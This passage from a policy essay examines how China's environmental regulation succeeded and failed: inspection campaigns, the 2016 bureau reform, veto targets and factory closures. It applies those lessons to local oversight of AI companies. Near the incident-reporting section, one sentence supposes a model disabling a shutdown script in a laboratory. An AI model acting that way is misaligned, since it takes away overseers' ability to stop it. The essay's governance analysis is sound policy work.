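The evidence on overall air quality is mixed. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* finds some lasting improvement, mainly in larger particles and sulphur dioxide, while the "Miracle Drug" study finds no significant fall in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or ozone. Air quality also depends on traffic and weather, so it is a less direct test than readings at the plants.

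Repeated visits did not solve the problem. A second national round two years after the first had a weaker effect on power plants, perhaps because managers had learned how seriously to take the inspections. Inspectors were still finding old problems in June 2025, when China Daily reported that they had criticised Wuhai, a coal city in Inner Mongolia where the regional government had told coking companies to upgrade or switch to cleaner technology by the end of 2023.

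An AI company could respond to an inspection much as the power plants did. It could tighten a chatbot's filters for a month and then loosen them, at almost no cost.

### Moving regulators out of local hands

In May 2010 the government of Guzhen county, in Anhui province, removed six environmental officials, including the head of the bureau. They had inspected a rubber factory three times in 20 days, which the county said was bad for attracting investment. The county could remove them because county governments controlled their environmental bureaus' funding and senior appointments.

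Under a reform that began in 2016, county bureaus became branches of the city bureau, which now sets their tasks, funds them and appoints their leaders. Provincial bureaus gained less control over city bureaus. They gained the power to nominate the heads of city bureaus, but those bureaus remained part of the city government, and the city's Party committee kept a say in appointments.

Counties switched at different times, so *Organizing regulatory structure and local air quality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) could compare those that had switched with those that had not. In counties that had switched, the air quality index, which rises with pollution, was 8.6 per cent lower after 14 weeks and 25.1 per cent lower after 24. County bureaus also became more likely to penalise polluters.

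An improvement of a quarter is surprisingly large for a change in who employs the inspectors. Data from 271 cities between 2015 and 2018 suggest that a combined index of industrial air pollution fell by only about 3 per cent, although sulphur dioxide emissions fell by roughly a third. The number of investigations did not rise, but each air pollution penalty was followed by a larger cut in emissions. This suggests that the main problem before the reform was interference by local leaders and companies rather than a shortage of staff, which would have shown up as too few investigations.

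The reform also seems to have reduced false reporting. Between 2014 and 2020, official figures for fine particles moved closer to satellite estimates after a province adopted it. The benefit was smaller in places with higher growth targets and may have disappeared where the targets were highest, so pressure for growth can apparently weaken the remedy as well as the original rule.

Officials described the drawbacks in interviews. Some inspectors in Hebei had to travel to the city to get every notice they issued stamped, which took at least a day a week. Many county staff did not meet the city's hiring standards, so the county still paid them even though they now worked for the city, and the county had little reason to support them. Others lost the chance to be promoted to different county departments. In Zhejiang, an environmental official who used to sit in the front row at county meetings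 now sat in the third, and the agency had lost its influence over departments whose help it needed.

Li and colleagues found that the reform brought a smaller improvement in counties far from the city government, where supervision is harder. City officials also know less than county officials about individual factories. Better internet coverage seemed to help, since the reform reduced pollution more in cities that had it.

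Beijing has not always kept such reforms in place. In 1998 it began putting local drug regulators under their provincial agencies, but by 2008 food and drug regulation had returned to local control. *Central–Local Relations* finds that Beijing's interest in recentralising environmental regulation, and its ability to do so, have also varied considerably.

### When one failure blocks promotion

Beijing can also hold local leaders responsible for bad results, rather than remove regulators from their control. In *The Role of Career Incentives in Environmental Regulation*, Wu, Feng and Ma studied a veto target for pollution in 286 cities. Industrial sulphur dioxide emissions fell significantly. Companies adopted cleaner production and treated more of their waste gas, and officials who met their targets were more likely to be promoted. But only the pollutants that counted in officials' evaluations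 declined.

In 2018 most provinces made any major workplace accident (one with at least three deaths) an automatic bar to promotion. SCCEI's *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials* summarises a study of how the rule affected 276 cities between 2015 and 2022. The researchers, who include Zhou Li'an, compared what local governments did in the 28 days before and after each major accident.

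Before the veto, officials tried to make up for an accident. Company registrations rose by 9.7 per cent and environmental penalties by 2.8 per cent, and sulphur dioxide emissions fell. Young mayors and others with good promotion prospects responded most. The newly registered companies had less capital on average, which suggests that officials were rushing weak applications through and that some of the extra effort was for show. After the veto, neither registrations nor penalties changed significantly following an accident.

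Major accidents fell by 83 per cent, from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022. The veto probably explains only part of this decline. Workplaces had been getting safer for years, and the pandemic disrupted production in 2022. Some officials may also have hidden deaths, as they may have done under the earlier limits.

SCCEI describes officials after the veto as "lying flat", or giving up. The results show only that officials stopped making an extra effort, not that they did less than usual. But in 2019 the central government complained that overuse of vetoes was leading officials to neglect their work. This fits the earlier illustration, in which officials who can no longer win promotion are motivated only by their own concern for safety.

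Air quality targets seem to avoid some of this problem. Cao and colleagues found that officials were more likely to be punished the further their city fell short, so they still had a reason to limit the shortfall once the target was out of reach. Stricter central supervision also reduced officials' tendency to relax after their city had met its target. For AI, a penalty that grows with the number and seriousness of violations would probably work better than a veto triggered by a single incident. Under a veto, a mayor whose city had an incident in February would have no career reason to supervise AI companies for the rest of the year.

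Officials can also do absurd things to meet targets. In 2010, as an energy-saving deadline approached, Anping county in Hebei cut off electricity to one area after another for 22 hours at a time. Inside Climate News' *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency* reports that the cuts affected at least two hospitals and a set of traffic lights. Other local governments made illegal last-minute power cuts, according to Jin (2013). *Command without control*, which draws on extensive fieldwork, concludes that binding targets led officials to enforce environmental rules strictly, but that poor data and the lack of an independent monitoring agency left Beijing with little control over the results.

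### What blunt closures cost

When targets fail, higher-level leaders sometimes resort to blanket factory closures. Van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* describes a case in Linyi, Shandong, where inspectors found serious violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor. Five days later the city ordered 57 large factories to stop production, including some that regulators had certified as compliant, and soon told 412 more to cut output.

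By May, fine-particle pollution had fallen by 25 per cent. Part of that fall may have been seasonal, because northern Chinese cities burn more coal in winter. A senior local official estimated that the measures eliminated 60,000 jobs and led to defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans. The city lifted the ban after several months because it faced a debt crisis.

Linyi was an extreme case of a common practice. Between 2010 and 2015, authorities forced factories to stop or reduce production in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities. Van der Kamp finds that these measures improved air quality more than conventional regulation did. But output later recovered, and officials went back to protecting polluters.

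Closures can even protect the officials who caused the problem. *Clean Air at What Cost?* (Goron 2023), an interview with van der Kamp, includes one local official's explanation that investigators ask which regulator failed to act when monitoring catches a single polluter, but not when every factory closes. Van der Kamp also says that anti-corruption investigations were associated with lower pollution, while central environmental inspections seemed to have little long-term effect. This may be because an investigation can break up the relationship between an official and a company, while an inspection leaves it in place.

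### Who controls the local AI regulators

Local cyberspace offices look more like environmental bureaus before the 2016 reform than after it. Shanghai's office, for example, is a working body of the municipal Party committee, and the city funds it. In 2019 it came under the supervision of the city's propaganda department, according to the Shanghai Cyberspace Administration's *中共上海市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室2019年度决算*.

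Other cities have similar arrangements. The Guangzhou Cyberspace Administration is part of the city's Party committee, according to its *2020年中共广州市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室部门决算*. The Chongqing Cyberspace Administration became a separate institution in 2019 and spent 70.9 million yuan in 2020, 85 per cent more than the year before. About 97 per cent of its income came from general budget funds, according to its *中共重庆市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室2020年度部门决算公开说明*.

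Local CAC offices are probably more independent of mayors and industry departments than environmental bureaus were, because they belong to the Party committee instead of the government. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) notes that the central CAC is both a state institution and a Party body with close ties to the propaganda system, and that local offices have the same structure. But the local Party secretary, who heads the committee, is also responsible for the local economy. It is unclear how much say the central CAC has in choosing the heads of local offices.

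They also have some duty to promote technology. The Shanghai and Chongqing offices are both responsible for advancing their city's digital development as well as its cybersecurity. This conflict of interest is weaker than it would be if the offices recruited AI companies, but it gives even the main local regulator some reason to welcome new services.

If Beijing copied the environmental reform, city cyberspace offices would become branches of the provincial offices. Provincial offices would still answer to provincial Party secretaries, so the reform would not shield cyberspace offices from pressure by a province that wants to become an AI hub. Putting provincial offices under the central CAC would shield them more, but would also cut them off from the local police and industry departments whose help they need.

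### Scoring, testing and reporting

Cybersecurity already counts in officials' evaluations. Party rules from 2017 make the head of each Party committee chiefly responsible for cybersecurity in that area. The results of cybersecurity assessments go to the departments that manage officials' careers, as an important part of each official's overall evaluation. The national rules don't set a weight for cybersecurity, so it could matter a lot in one province and very little in another. The rules protect networks and data, but don't cover most of the ways an AI service could harm its users. It is unclear whether any local government gives AI safety its own points in these evaluations.

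Testing before release still depends heavily on the company. Officials who review a public chatbot can question it themselves, but they cannot easily check the provider's claims about its training data. Chen reports that the MIIT-led centre building a safety benchmark has said that current frameworks do not meet the needs of safety governance. Its benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks, using automated stress tests and human reviewers. This could give regulators a common test for comparing models, but the companies that help design it may prefer tests that their own models can pass.

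Beijing still learns of serious incidents mostly through the provinces. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. The provincial office must then report the most serious ones to the central CAC within an hour. These deadlines leave local officials much less time to hesitate than they had in Wuhan.

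The rules would cover an AI agent that broke into a company's network, but probably not a model that disabled a shutdown script in a laboratory without harming anything. The CAC's public reporting platform bypasses the provinces, but it relies on someone outside the company noticing the problem.

### Discouraging wasteful competition

Beijing could also weaken the motive to neglect safety by limiting how hard local governments compete for companies. Since August 2024, national rules have barred local governments from giving particular companies tax breaks or selective subsidies unless national law or the State Council allows it. But a subsidy open to anyone who applies may escape the ban, even if officials designed it for one company.

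Beijing's 2025 warnings about duplicated investment in AI were less specific. It wanted to avoid the overcapacity it had seen in electric vehicles. Fortune reported that when Zhang Kailin, an official at the planning agency, spoke against a "follow-the-crowd" approach in August, he did not say which part of the industry had too much investment. A city could easily assume he meant others.

Through its drive for a "correct view of political achievements," the Party tries to change officials' own motives. It tells them to avoid showy projects and inflated figures and to seek results that last. In principle this should help safety, because preventing accidents rarely produces visible results. But unless superiors change whom they promote, officials may just describe the same projects in new language.

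No one has yet measured the effect of either drive on AI subsidies. The early signs are not encouraging, since at least eight districts and zones published similar plans to subsidise OpenClaw within days of each other, about seven months after Zhang's warning. But they might have offered more without the warning, and some cities may have quietly dropped their plans. A proper test would compare subsidies before and after the new rules in places where higher levels of government enforced them to different degrees.

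Even if the drives stop cities from paying subsidies, they may not improve enforcement much. Cities could compete instead by reviewing filings faster or inspecting less, which costs their budgets nothing.

### Is AI easier to control than pollution?

Beijing has some advantages with AI that it lacked with pollution. Only a few Chinese companies can train the most advanced models, while thousands of factories pollute the air. The central CAC can deal with these companies directly, without relying on mayors. In July 2021 it opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York. It also stopped DiDi from registering new users, as DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts.

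The CAC also oversees an investment fund that holds "golden shares", small stakes that carry special rights, in major digital companies. According to the Diplomat, the CAC has more political weight than an ordinary ministry because it sits directly under the Party leadership. Beijing has treated control of online content as a priority from the start, whereas it rewarded growth for decades before it took pollution seriously. The freeze on new robotaxi permits suggests Beijing can also act quickly on physical dangers when companies need its permission to expand.

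These advantages are greatest when a company needs approval to launch a public service, and much smaller for models it uses only in-house. Having few companies to oversee also doesn't guarantee that officials can control them. The power plants answerable to Beijing were the quickest to pollute again after inspections. A provincial office might find it just as hard to discipline a leading AI company that the central government sees as essential to competing with the United States.

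AI becomes harder to control as more people use it. Regulators dealt with thousands of AI products in the 2026 campaign alone, and a developer can build another on an existing model in days. Factories need permits, electricity and deliveries, but a companion app can close and reopen under another name, and a company in any province can run a downloaded model on its own computers without telling anyone.

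Local offices would have to find most of these services on top of their other work, much of which is minor but constant, such as handling online complaints about late-night noise or neighbourhood pollution. An office with a few dozen staff cannot test every app in its city, and a local leader's wishes are most likely to affect enforcement when the office chooses which ones to test. If the office inspects other companies first, a valued company can avoid scrutiny without the Party secretary ordering anyone to ignore it.
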